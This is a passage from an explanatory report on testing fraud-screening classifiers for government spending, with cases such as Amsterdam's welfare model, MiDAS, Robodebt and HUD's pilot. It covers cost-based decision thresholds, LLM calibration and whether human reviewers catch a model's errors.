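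GAO describes a separate audit in which the SBA's inspector general drew a statistical sample of 176 loans from 25,634 that matched a Do Not Pay record. The inspector general concluded that the SBA had resolved only 84 appropriately and that the files for the others did not adequately support the decision to clear the loan. "Cleared" would therefore be a poor label for training or testing a model, although the inadequate files don't prove that the borrowers were ineligible.

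A flag can also be correct but of no use to investigators. The SBA sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals for likely fraud in its pandemic disaster loan program. Officials in the inspector general's office told GAO that about 2 million were not actionable, for example because they were duplicates or lacked the data an investigator would need. A backtest does not measure whether flags are actionable unless someone asks investigators which ones they could have pursued.

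A classifier's test results could depend heavily on which cases are labeled as fraud. In June 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated that the agency had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans. The SBA's own estimate of likely fraud, published the same month, was about $36 billion and drew on the agency's screening process. Testing that process against the loans the SBA counted as likely fraud would partly compare it with its own output.

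### Medicare claims and procurement texts

Savings figures can mislead in a similar way. Since 2011, Medicare's Fraud Prevention System has run statistical models over claims from doctors, hospitals and suppliers and passed suspicious providers to investigators. CMS identified $210.7 million in savings for the system's second year. The health department's inspector general certified $54.2 million after adjusting for what the government could expect to recover or avoid paying. That was $1.34 for each dollar spent on the system. Neither savings figure measures how many flagged providers were honest or how many of the dishonest ones investigators would have found without the system.

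Researchers testing classifiers on procurement texts usually have no confirmed fraud cases, so they choose something easier to label. In *A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement*, Torres, Riofrío and colleagues (2026) looked for accusations in comments that participants posted about public tenders in Ecuador. Three people labeled 5,005 comments and marked 143 as accusatory, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.72).

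The method first sorts the comments into five clusters by wording and keeps only the cluster richest in accusations. A trained classifier then judges the 962 comments in that cluster. On those, it reached 84 percent precision and 91 percent recall.

The whole method has lower recall than the classifier alone because its first step lost 21 of the 143 accusations. If the classifier finds 91 percent of the remaining 122, the method finds about 111 of the 143, or 78 percent. Torres and colleagues tested by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and not on later tenders. The figures may therefore overstate performance on next year's comments, which could use different words for new kinds of misconduct.

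An accusation does not prove fraud, since a losing bidder may accuse an honest official. A successful conspiracy may also attract no comments. The method could help auditors decide which complaints to read first, and its precision applies only to that task.

Torres and colleagues say that LLMs are still rarely applied to corruption. They cite an earlier test of how well three small models, including GPT-4o mini, detected accusatory phrases. The models had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.97, which is the chance that a model scores a random accusatory phrase above a random ordinary one. Their precision was still very low because accusations were rare. Stronger models would probably do better now, but a high AUC still wouldn't guarantee useful flags.

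### Silent running

An agency can avoid leakage and memory by testing on cases whose outcomes do not exist yet. In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the classifier screens new awards and stores its flags with the date, but nobody acts on them. The staff who choose awards to investigate do not see the flags and work as usual.

Suppose that after three months the staff have chosen 75 awards and the classifier has flagged 75, with 15 on both lists. Investigators then examine all 135 awards and a random sample of the rest, in mixed order and without knowing how each was chosen. This gives a fair comparison with current practice, and the random sample shows what both missed. For awards that only the classifier flagged, investigators should rely as far as possible on records the agency already holds, to avoid burdening recipients.

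Silent running is slow because some problems take years to discover. It can also put officials in an awkward position if a stored flag points to serious fraud while the agency is still paying out the money. The agency should decide beforehand how to respond. For example, it could have an investigator outside the test review the highest-scoring awards each week, and record every case where the investigator intervenes.

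### Amsterdam's welfare trial

Amsterdam tested a screening model more carefully than most governments do, and published enough for outsiders to see what happened. The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first review of welfare applications from caseworkers, who send doubtful applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find real errors in a larger share of them.

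Smart Check was a model trained on 3,400 past investigations, not an LLM. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefit claims. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, but as in silent running, the results had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. After the city changed the weights of the training cases, the gap largely disappeared in tests. The model also appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

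The live pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved investigation. The pattern of wrongful flags also reversed, with women and Dutch nationals now wrongly flagged more often. In late November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, although some of the team wanted another 12 months of testing. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

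The excess of flags has a likely explanation in the past cases. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If half of the training cases were positive and the scores were accurate for them, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. To convert the odds to a population in which 7 percent are positive, one multiplies by 0.07 / 0.93:

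1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 percent

The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 to correspond to a 56 percent chance in that population. This estimate is rough because 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true share, and because the people they chose to investigate probably differed from others in ways the 15 facts did not capture.

Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed pattern of wrongful flags is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If the pilot produced 80 wrongful flags, for instance, a model that treated men and women alike could easily have flagged 44 women and 36 men. The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and 1,600 applications may have been too few to settle the question.

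Accounts of the pilot differ on whether people screened applications alongside the model. Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The City of Amsterdam wrote in its public algorithm register that an enforcement employee would check the model's label. This check may be the human review that Pulitzer Center describes, but someone who checks a label is not judging the application independently. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers must rely on their earlier record, and the applications may have changed since then.

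Even so, the pilot was useful because it led the city to drop the model after months of use rather than years, even though the model had looked better than caseworkers in internal tests. The city then went back to the caseworkers, although its analysis had found that their wrongful flags were uneven too.

### HUD's ten grantees

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved faster. It sends out about $77 billion a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators in July 2026 that the department does not know how grantees spend the money. Its new AI tool is supposed to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a grantee makes to a vendor. FedScoop reported that HUD had tried the tool on ten grantees and that Dennis called the pilot a "great success" and was working toward a September 30 launch.

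Suppose the tool made no mistake with any of the ten. The rule of three is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact formula behind it gives an upper limit on *p*, the share of all grantees for whom the tool would make a mistake:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The tool could therefore fail for about 26 percent of grantees and still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect pilot. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would require 59 grantees without an error, and lowering it to 1 percent would require 299. If HUD picked cooperative grantees with tidy records, these limits are too low.

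HUD might answer that ten grantees make thousands of payments. This helps less than it seems to, because payments by the same grantee resemble one another. They often come from the same accounting system and go to the same vendors, so the tool may get all of them right or all of them wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

effective sample = payments / (1 + (payments per grantee − 1) × similarity)

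Similarity is 0 when payments by the same grantee are no more alike than payments by different grantees, and 1 when each grantee's payments are all the same. At a similarity of 0.1, a sample of 2,000 payments, with 200 from each of ten grantees, provides about as much information as 96 independent payments.

It is also unclear what succeeded. A pilot could collect invoices smoothly from ten honest grantees without testing whether the system can recognize a bad invoice. To test that, HUD would need to include grantees with known problems or have its own staff plant false invoices among the real ones.

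Outsiders have had little chance to ask about this. FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organizations and policy groups in September, and none had heard of the tool. It also did not appear in HUD's public inventory of AI uses, though a source at the agency said HUD was updating the list.

HUD could still run the tool at first without acting on its flags. Dennis has said that grantees may submit data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, so many payments will be weeks old by the time the tool processes them. Storing the flags for one more quarter while reviewers check a random sample would delay some recoveries, but it would give HUD an error rate before any grantee had to respond to a flag.

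## Weighing false flags against missed cases

A random sample can tell an agency how likely a flag is to be right. Whether that is likely enough depends on what the agency means to do about it, because an unnecessary review wastes a few hours while a wrongful cancellation can close a clinic. The costs of the two errors also fall on different people:

| Error | Cost | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
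| False flag | Staff time spent on the review | The agency |
| False flag | Delayed payment, lost services | The recipient and the people it serves |
| False flag | Legal costs, damaged reputation | The recipient, and the agency if it loses in court |
| Missed case | Lost money | Taxpayers, and honest applicants who could have had it |
| Missed case | Weaker deterrence | Programs that other cheats target later |

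### When a flag justifies acting

Suppose that acting on a correct flag brings a benefit and acting on a false one does harm, both measured against doing nothing. If the flag is right with probability *p*, the expected gain from acting is:

*p* × benefit − (1 − *p*) × harm

The gain is positive when *p* is above this threshold:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of the rule. The rule can justify acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

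Suppose a review costs $2,000 and would recover $100,000 from a bad award. The agency loses $2,000 if the flag is false and gains a net $98,000 if it is right. The threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 98,000), or 2 percent.

A cancellation might save $100,000 if the flag is right but do $300,000 of harm if it is wrong, because a hospital loses a service it needs. The threshold for cancelling would then be 300,000 / (300,000 + 100,000), or 75 percent. A flag from the screen with 15.4 percent precision therefore justifies the review but not the cancellation, even without considering any legal standard of proof.

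Applying these figures to that whole portfolio of 100,000 awards shows how much the choice of action matters:

| Policy | Gain on bad awards | Loss on sound awards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review every award | $98 million | $198 million | −$100 million |
| Review flagged awards | $88.2 million | $9.9 million | +$78.3 million |
| Cancel flagged awards | $90 million | $1,485 million | −$1,395 million |

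Doctors evaluate diagnostic tests in a similar way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares a test with treating everyone and treating nobody, since a test that can't beat both is not worth using. It also uses the threshold to set how much a false flag counts against a correct one. At a threshold of 75 percent, one wrongful cancellation offsets the gain from three correct ones, while at 2 percent, finding one bad award offsets 49 fruitless reviews.

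The thresholds are only as reliable as the cost estimates used to set them. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad awards they open, the average recovery falls to $50,000 and the review threshold rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. If instead an honest recipient has to spend $5,000 answering questions, the threshold rises from 2 percent to about 7 percent.

An agency that counts only its own expenses can set its threshold for canceling awards far too low. Suppose $15,000 of the $300,000 harm from a wrongful cancellation falls on the agency, as staff and legal costs. Its private threshold is then 15,000 / 115,000, or 13 percent, and canceling every flagged award looks sensible to the agency.

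An official can also easily count the same money twice, by listing $100,000 as the benefit of canceling a bad contract and another $100,000 as the cost of leaving it in place. This would lower the threshold from 75 to 60 percent. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known set of German credit data and recommends measuring every outcome from one baseline, the situation before the decision.

People will disagree about the value of a lost hospital service, but the agency may not need an exact figure. If a wrongful cancellation does between $100,000 and $600,000 of harm, the threshold is between 50 and 86 percent, and 15.4 percent is too low across that range.

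### Costs that designers left out

Two government systems from the 2010s, neither of which used a language model, show what can happen when a government gives little weight to false accusations. Michigan had good reasons to worry about missed cases when it commissioned one of them, MiDAS. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and a state auditor had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

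From October 2013, Michigan's MiDAS system decided unemployment fraud cases automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that 93 percent of the findings it made without human review were wrong, and that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings through August 2015 were false. Bridge Michigan reports that the state imposed large fines automatically. One woman declared bankruptcy. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement with people who said it had seized their property without due process.

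A flag that is right 7 percent of the time can justify a letter asking for pay records. It can justify a fine only if the benefit of each correct fine is more than 13 times the harm of each wrong one.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by averaging income. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and drew benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have earned income while on benefits and to owe money. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent, which puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in canceled and refunded debts.

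The latest part of that total is the A$475 million in compensation that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists another A$13.5 million for the applicants' legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. The payments cover only part of the harm. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that an official inquiry heard the scheme had led to at least three suicides. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the inquiry's final report as saying people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

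### Can the model's confidence serve as the probability?

Precision is an average over all flags, and some flags deserve more trust than others. An LLM classifier can state a probability for each award if the prompt asks for one. An official might hope to compare that probability directly with the threshold, and cancel a contract if the model puts it at 95 percent.

This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that awards it rates at 80 percent turn out to be bad about 80 percent of the time. To test it, the agency groups the flags by stated probability and has reviewers label a random sample from each group. The results for 400 flags might look like this (the numbers are invented):

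| Stated probability that the award is bad | Flags reviewed | Confirmed | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 80% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 95% | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The model ranks the flags correctly, since awards with higher numbers are more often bad, but the numbers can't be used as probabilities. An official who took 95 percent literally would cancel contracts that had only a 24 percent chance of being bad, far below the 75 percent threshold for canceling.

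Expected calibration error summarizes such a table as the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 67.5 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the award is bad and 0 if it isn't. A flag at 95 percent has a squared difference of 0.9025 if it is false and 0.0025 if it is correct.

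A useless model can do well on both scores. If 1 percent of awards are bad, a model that gives every award a probability of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated and has a low Brier score of 0.0099, but its output doesn't distinguish bad awards from good ones. An agency therefore has to check how well the model ranks awards as well as how well it is calibrated. It should also check which answer the probability refers to, because 90 percent confidence in "not wasteful" means a 10 percent chance that the award is wasteful.

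#### What recent tests found

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models used to judge other systems' output stated much more confidence than their accuracy warranted. The best models have since improved. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence.

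Labeling text is closer to what a spending classifier does. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models to label passages for qualities such as persuasion and politeness and to state their confidence. The median calibration error across 15 tasks was about 7 points for Claude Opus 5, 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the median task, Sol was at least 90 percent confident about 76 percent of the passages and labeled 74 percent of those correctly.

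Good calibration on one category is little evidence of good calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It was well calibrated on Indian English dialect. When it rated empathy in support conversations, it was at least 90 percent confident on 78 percent of them, but only 38 percent of those ratings were right, which is close to chance. They advise checking confidence against a small labeled set for each category. A model whose confidence is reliable for late invoices still needs a separate test for waste.

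*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical problems that it thought it could probably settle. It gave itself a 62 percent chance on average and settled 10 percent. A classifier may well overstate its confidence most on the awards that are hardest to judge.

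Some models flag nearly everything. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if companies' financial statements were consistent. Nine of 14 test runs flagged 95 to 100 percent of the 43 clean statements, while one flagged none. The main comparison used a single prompt with a checklist of relationships to verify, which may have encouraged models to find faults. Still, if a model flags every clean statement, its flags are no evidence of an error, however confident it sounds.

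#### Better ways to get a probability

An agency that runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, which commercial services rarely reveal. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these probabilities, on 11 open-weight models, with confidence scores obtained by asking the model to state its confidence or to answer repeatedly. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 74 to 77 percent of the time with the internal probabilities and 57 to 66 percent of the time with the other methods. Confidence stated on a verbal scale had the best calibration, but it was worse than the internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

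A model's internal probabilities don't always help separate its correct judgments from its wrong ones. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models judge whether passages answered a search query. In one test, Gemma's average confidence was 98.7 percent when it correctly called a passage relevant and 98.9 percent when it did so wrongly.

If the classifier ranks awards well but its stated probabilities are wrong, the agency can correct them. The simplest method is to replace each stated probability with the observed share, so that 95 percent in the table becomes 24 percent. Platt scaling does the same with a smooth curve fitted to the labeled cases. *Pinocchio* (2026) fitted it on 100 labeled examples per model, which cut the calibration error and left the ranking unchanged. For a rare problem, 100 random awards would include only about one bad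 award, so the agency needs a larger or stratified sample.

The correction also has to come from a portfolio with the same prevalence, or the corrected figures will be wrong too. Such a mismatch probably explains why Amsterdam's welfare model flagged too many people.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's uncorrected confidence only to sort outputs into groups, then estimates accuracy by auditing a sample from each group. The groups have to suit the model, however. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found that GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9 on a set of coding tasks, so an office that sent every output below 0.9 for human review would have had to review them all.

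### More flags than investigators

An office that reviews 300 files a year would need almost 20 years to review the 5,850 flags in the example. Each review displaces another, so clearing the 2 percent threshold is not enough to justify one. The office has to rank the flags by the expected gain from reviewing each.

| Award | Probability it is bad | Recoverable | Expected recovery | Hours to review | Expected recovery per hour |
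|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $20,000 | $12,000 | 10 | $1,200 |
| B | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 200 | $500 |
| C | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 | 20 | $1,500 |

Sorting by probability puts A first, and sorting by expected dollars puts B first. If the office is short of hours and has many awards of each kind, C is the best choice. Spending 200 hours on ten awards like C should recover $300,000, three times as much as spending them on one award like B.

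Ranking by dollar value depends on accurate amounts. The Veterans Affairs tool mistakenly valued $35,000 contracts at $34 million, which would have put them at the top of such a list. People who cheat on small amounts could also infer from this ranking that nobody will look at them, which is another reason to keep some audits random.

If a flag stops payment, a long review queue does harm by delaying legitimate payments. A state audit found that Michigan had about 800,000 open unemployment-fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants had to wait too. An agency can limit this harm by freezing no more payments than its staff can check within a few weeks, and releasing any payment they haven't checked by then.

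### Who receives the false flags

The same mistake harms some recipients much more than others. Experts who spoke to FedScoop about the housing department's planned tool worried that small awardees would not have the budget to counter AI errors. Suppose a mistaken payment freeze costs a university $5,000 in borrowing, but forces a small shelter to close for a month, at a cost of $200,000 to the people who rely on it. If a correct freeze saves $100,000 in either case, freezing a payment is worthwhile only when the probability that the freeze is correct exceeds about 5 percent for the university and 67 percent for the shelter.

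Small recipients may give up without contesting a false flag because a lawyer would cost more than the grant. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that the flags are right, and an agency that learns of its mistakes only through successful appeals will mostly find those involving large recipients.

False flags can also be more common in one group. To check, an agency compares the share of sound awards that the classifier flags in each group, which is one minus specificity. The figures here are invented:

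| | Small recipients | Large recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad awards | 100 | 200 |
| Bad awards flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Sound awards flagged | 190 | 90 |
| Share of all awards flagged | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of sound awards flagged | 10% | 5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 30% | 64% |

The overall flag rates are nearly equal, yet an honest small recipient is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest large one. Even if the classifier flagged 5 percent of sound awards in both groups, precision would be 46 percent for small recipients and 64 percent for large ones, because bad awards are less common among small recipients. The share of sound awards flagged is the right measure for comparing harm to honest people, but whether acting on a flag is worthwhile in either group still depends on that group's precision.

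Small samples can hide such gaps. With 200 sound awards from each group, the margin of error on a difference between 10 and 5 percent is about 5 points, as large as the difference. With 500 from each, it is about 3 points.

Leaving a characteristic out of the data doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not collect taxpayers' race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods. They estimated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

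Much of the racial gap in audit rates arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The main program the IRS used to select these claimants for audit was designed to find overclaimed credits, not all unpaid tax. Using nearly 72,000 random audits, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing returns. Black claimants were audited more often than others when returns were chosen to find overclaimed credits, but less often when they were chosen to find the largest total of unpaid tax. The claimants who owed the most tended to be hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

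Selecting audits by total unpaid tax would have reduced the racial disparity in this case and found more money, although each audit would have cost more. Dollar-weighted ranking may not reduce disparities elsewhere. A higher audit rate does not by itself show a higher false-flag rate, because some groups may make more errors than others. But among people who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants were still audited more often, so the amount owed does not explain the gap. An audit can also harm a taxpayer who has done nothing wrong, because the IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds until the audit ends.

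### The cost of not screening

A good reply to these worries is that unscreened spending also has victims. A company that wins a contract by posing as a disabled veteran's business takes the work from a business that a disabled veteran does own. Michigan's unemployment system also suffered real fraud during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered.

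People who select cases by hand also make mistakes. Before Amsterdam tried a model, its caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, an expert compared labels from trained people and language models without knowing which was which. The expert consistently preferred the models' labels for 12 categories and the people's for 15.

A fair test therefore compares the classifier with current practice, not with an error-free process. In the backtest example, 45 of the 300 awards that staff chose were bad, compared with 60 of the 300 that the classifier chose. An agency that rejected the classifier because it makes mistakes would have 15 more fruitless reviews and 15 more missed cases every year.

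This argument is much stronger for reviews than for cancellations. Deterrence might make a correct cancellation worth more than the $100,000 it saves directly. But if 15.4 percent of flags are correct and each wrong cancellation does $300,000 of harm, each correct one would have to be worth more than $1.65 million to justify cancelling based on the flags.

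## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Having people review flags before anyone acts on them is a safeguard only if the reviewers catch the false ones. If they reject every false flag, a classifier with 15 percent precision wastes staff time but does little other harm. Sahil Lavingia relied on this reasoning when he said that no Veterans Affairs contract ended without human review. Rules that require human oversight of high-stakes systems rely on it too.

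To correct a false flag, a reviewer needs the whole file and enough time to read it. Someone who saw only the model's extract of the ceiling-lift contract would have had no more evidence than the model that the contract should be kept. The reviewer also needs the expertise to recognize what a service is for, and the authority to reject the flag, which the humanities endowment's acting chairman lacked when DOGE overruled his objections. The reviewer must also know how the flag arose. A reviewer who sees only the word "munchable" may not realize that the program read just the first 10,000 characters, and so may not check the later pages.

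### Review conditions at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025, the department told staff that a contract was on a list for possible termination, according to an internal email that ProPublica obtained. Anyone who found this unacceptable was to send a justification up the chain of command, explaining in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or about 40 words, why the contract was essential to the health system's statutory purposes. One employee recalled having just a few hours to respond.

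These conditions made it easier to give up a contract than to defend it, because the contract stayed on the list if the employee did nothing. The email also asked whether the contract was essential, which is a different question from whether it had been listed by mistake.

The email and the short deadlines predate Lavingia's tool, so they are not evidence of how staff reviewed its flags. Lavingia gave staff a list with the flagged contracts at the top. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract.

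The department told ProPublica that it would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. It also described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. If that account is accurate, the reviewers had expertise and several chances to catch a mistake. But they could still repeat an error if each reviewer started from the previous one's conclusion. The share of the 2,000 flagged contracts that reviewers decided to keep would be the most useful figure, but ProPublica could not establish how many the department had canceled.

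### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with newer AI tools and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the users are.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people catch a chatbot's errors, with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food aid. A control group of 31 worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent. The table shows how often caseworkers were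 right on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The caseworkers also could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy.

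The suggestions still helped overall because most of them were right. Across the 35 questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 18. With effects of that size, suggestions help on balance if more than 18 / (18 + 35), or 34 percent, of them are right. Every chatbot in the experiment was right much more often than that, but a classifier with 15 percent precision would not be. If the effects were the same size in award review, officials' accuracy on flagged awards would be about 10 percentage points lower when they saw the flag than when they didn't.

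People may be especially slow to correct a flag because it is an unfavorable judgment. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list of which answers were correct. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.6 points if they believed an AI had given the 5, and 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had. The difference was 22 percent in the researchers' regression. When the work deserved a 2, the supposed source of the mark made no significant difference.

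Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. The workers caught 82 percent of the planted errors that involved mistaken digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the definitions. By analogy, reviewers of spending flags might notice a misread contract value but overlook a misapplied exemption. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures than the rest. Veterans Affairs similarly required a written justification only from staff who objected.

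AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which a data test turned up a warning sign of fraud. Of the auditors who had developed the test themselves, 54 percent said that more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company's management, compared with 26 percent of those who had inherited the test. The study's abstract, which Shipman (2025) reproduces, suggests that people feel less ownership of a test someone else built. The auditors who did not follow up were neglecting a real warning rather than accepting a false one, but reviewers who inherit a classifier from another team may also be less likely to follow up on signs that something is wrong.

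It also seems rare for anti-fraud professionals to understand how a model produced a flag. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey of these professionals, 6 percent felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions.

Expertise offers some protection against a model's errors. In an older experiment, summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists received wrong AI ratings for 12 of 40 mammograms. Accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets were less likely than the general public to follow wrong advice from a military decision aid.

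There is also good reason to doubt that the worst figures apply to professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and used the AI's help to correct their own mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

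### Explanations that persuade

Many classifiers print a short reason beside each flag. Two recent experiments suggest that these reasons often make a flag more convincing to reviewers without making mistakes easier to find.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

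| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Only the two-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. However, each group had 25 participants with eight problems each, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

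A larger experiment supports the same conclusion about one-sided explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and most also saw an explanation. The explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

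Confidence scores can have a similar effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If reviewers did the same with a classifier whose "95 percent" flags are right 24 percent of the time, as in the earlier calibration example, they would check those flags least carefully even though most of them are wrong.

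One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the model's flag. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including medical diagnoses and fake-news detection. People who had judged correctly before seeing wrong AI advice kept their answer 80 percent of the time.

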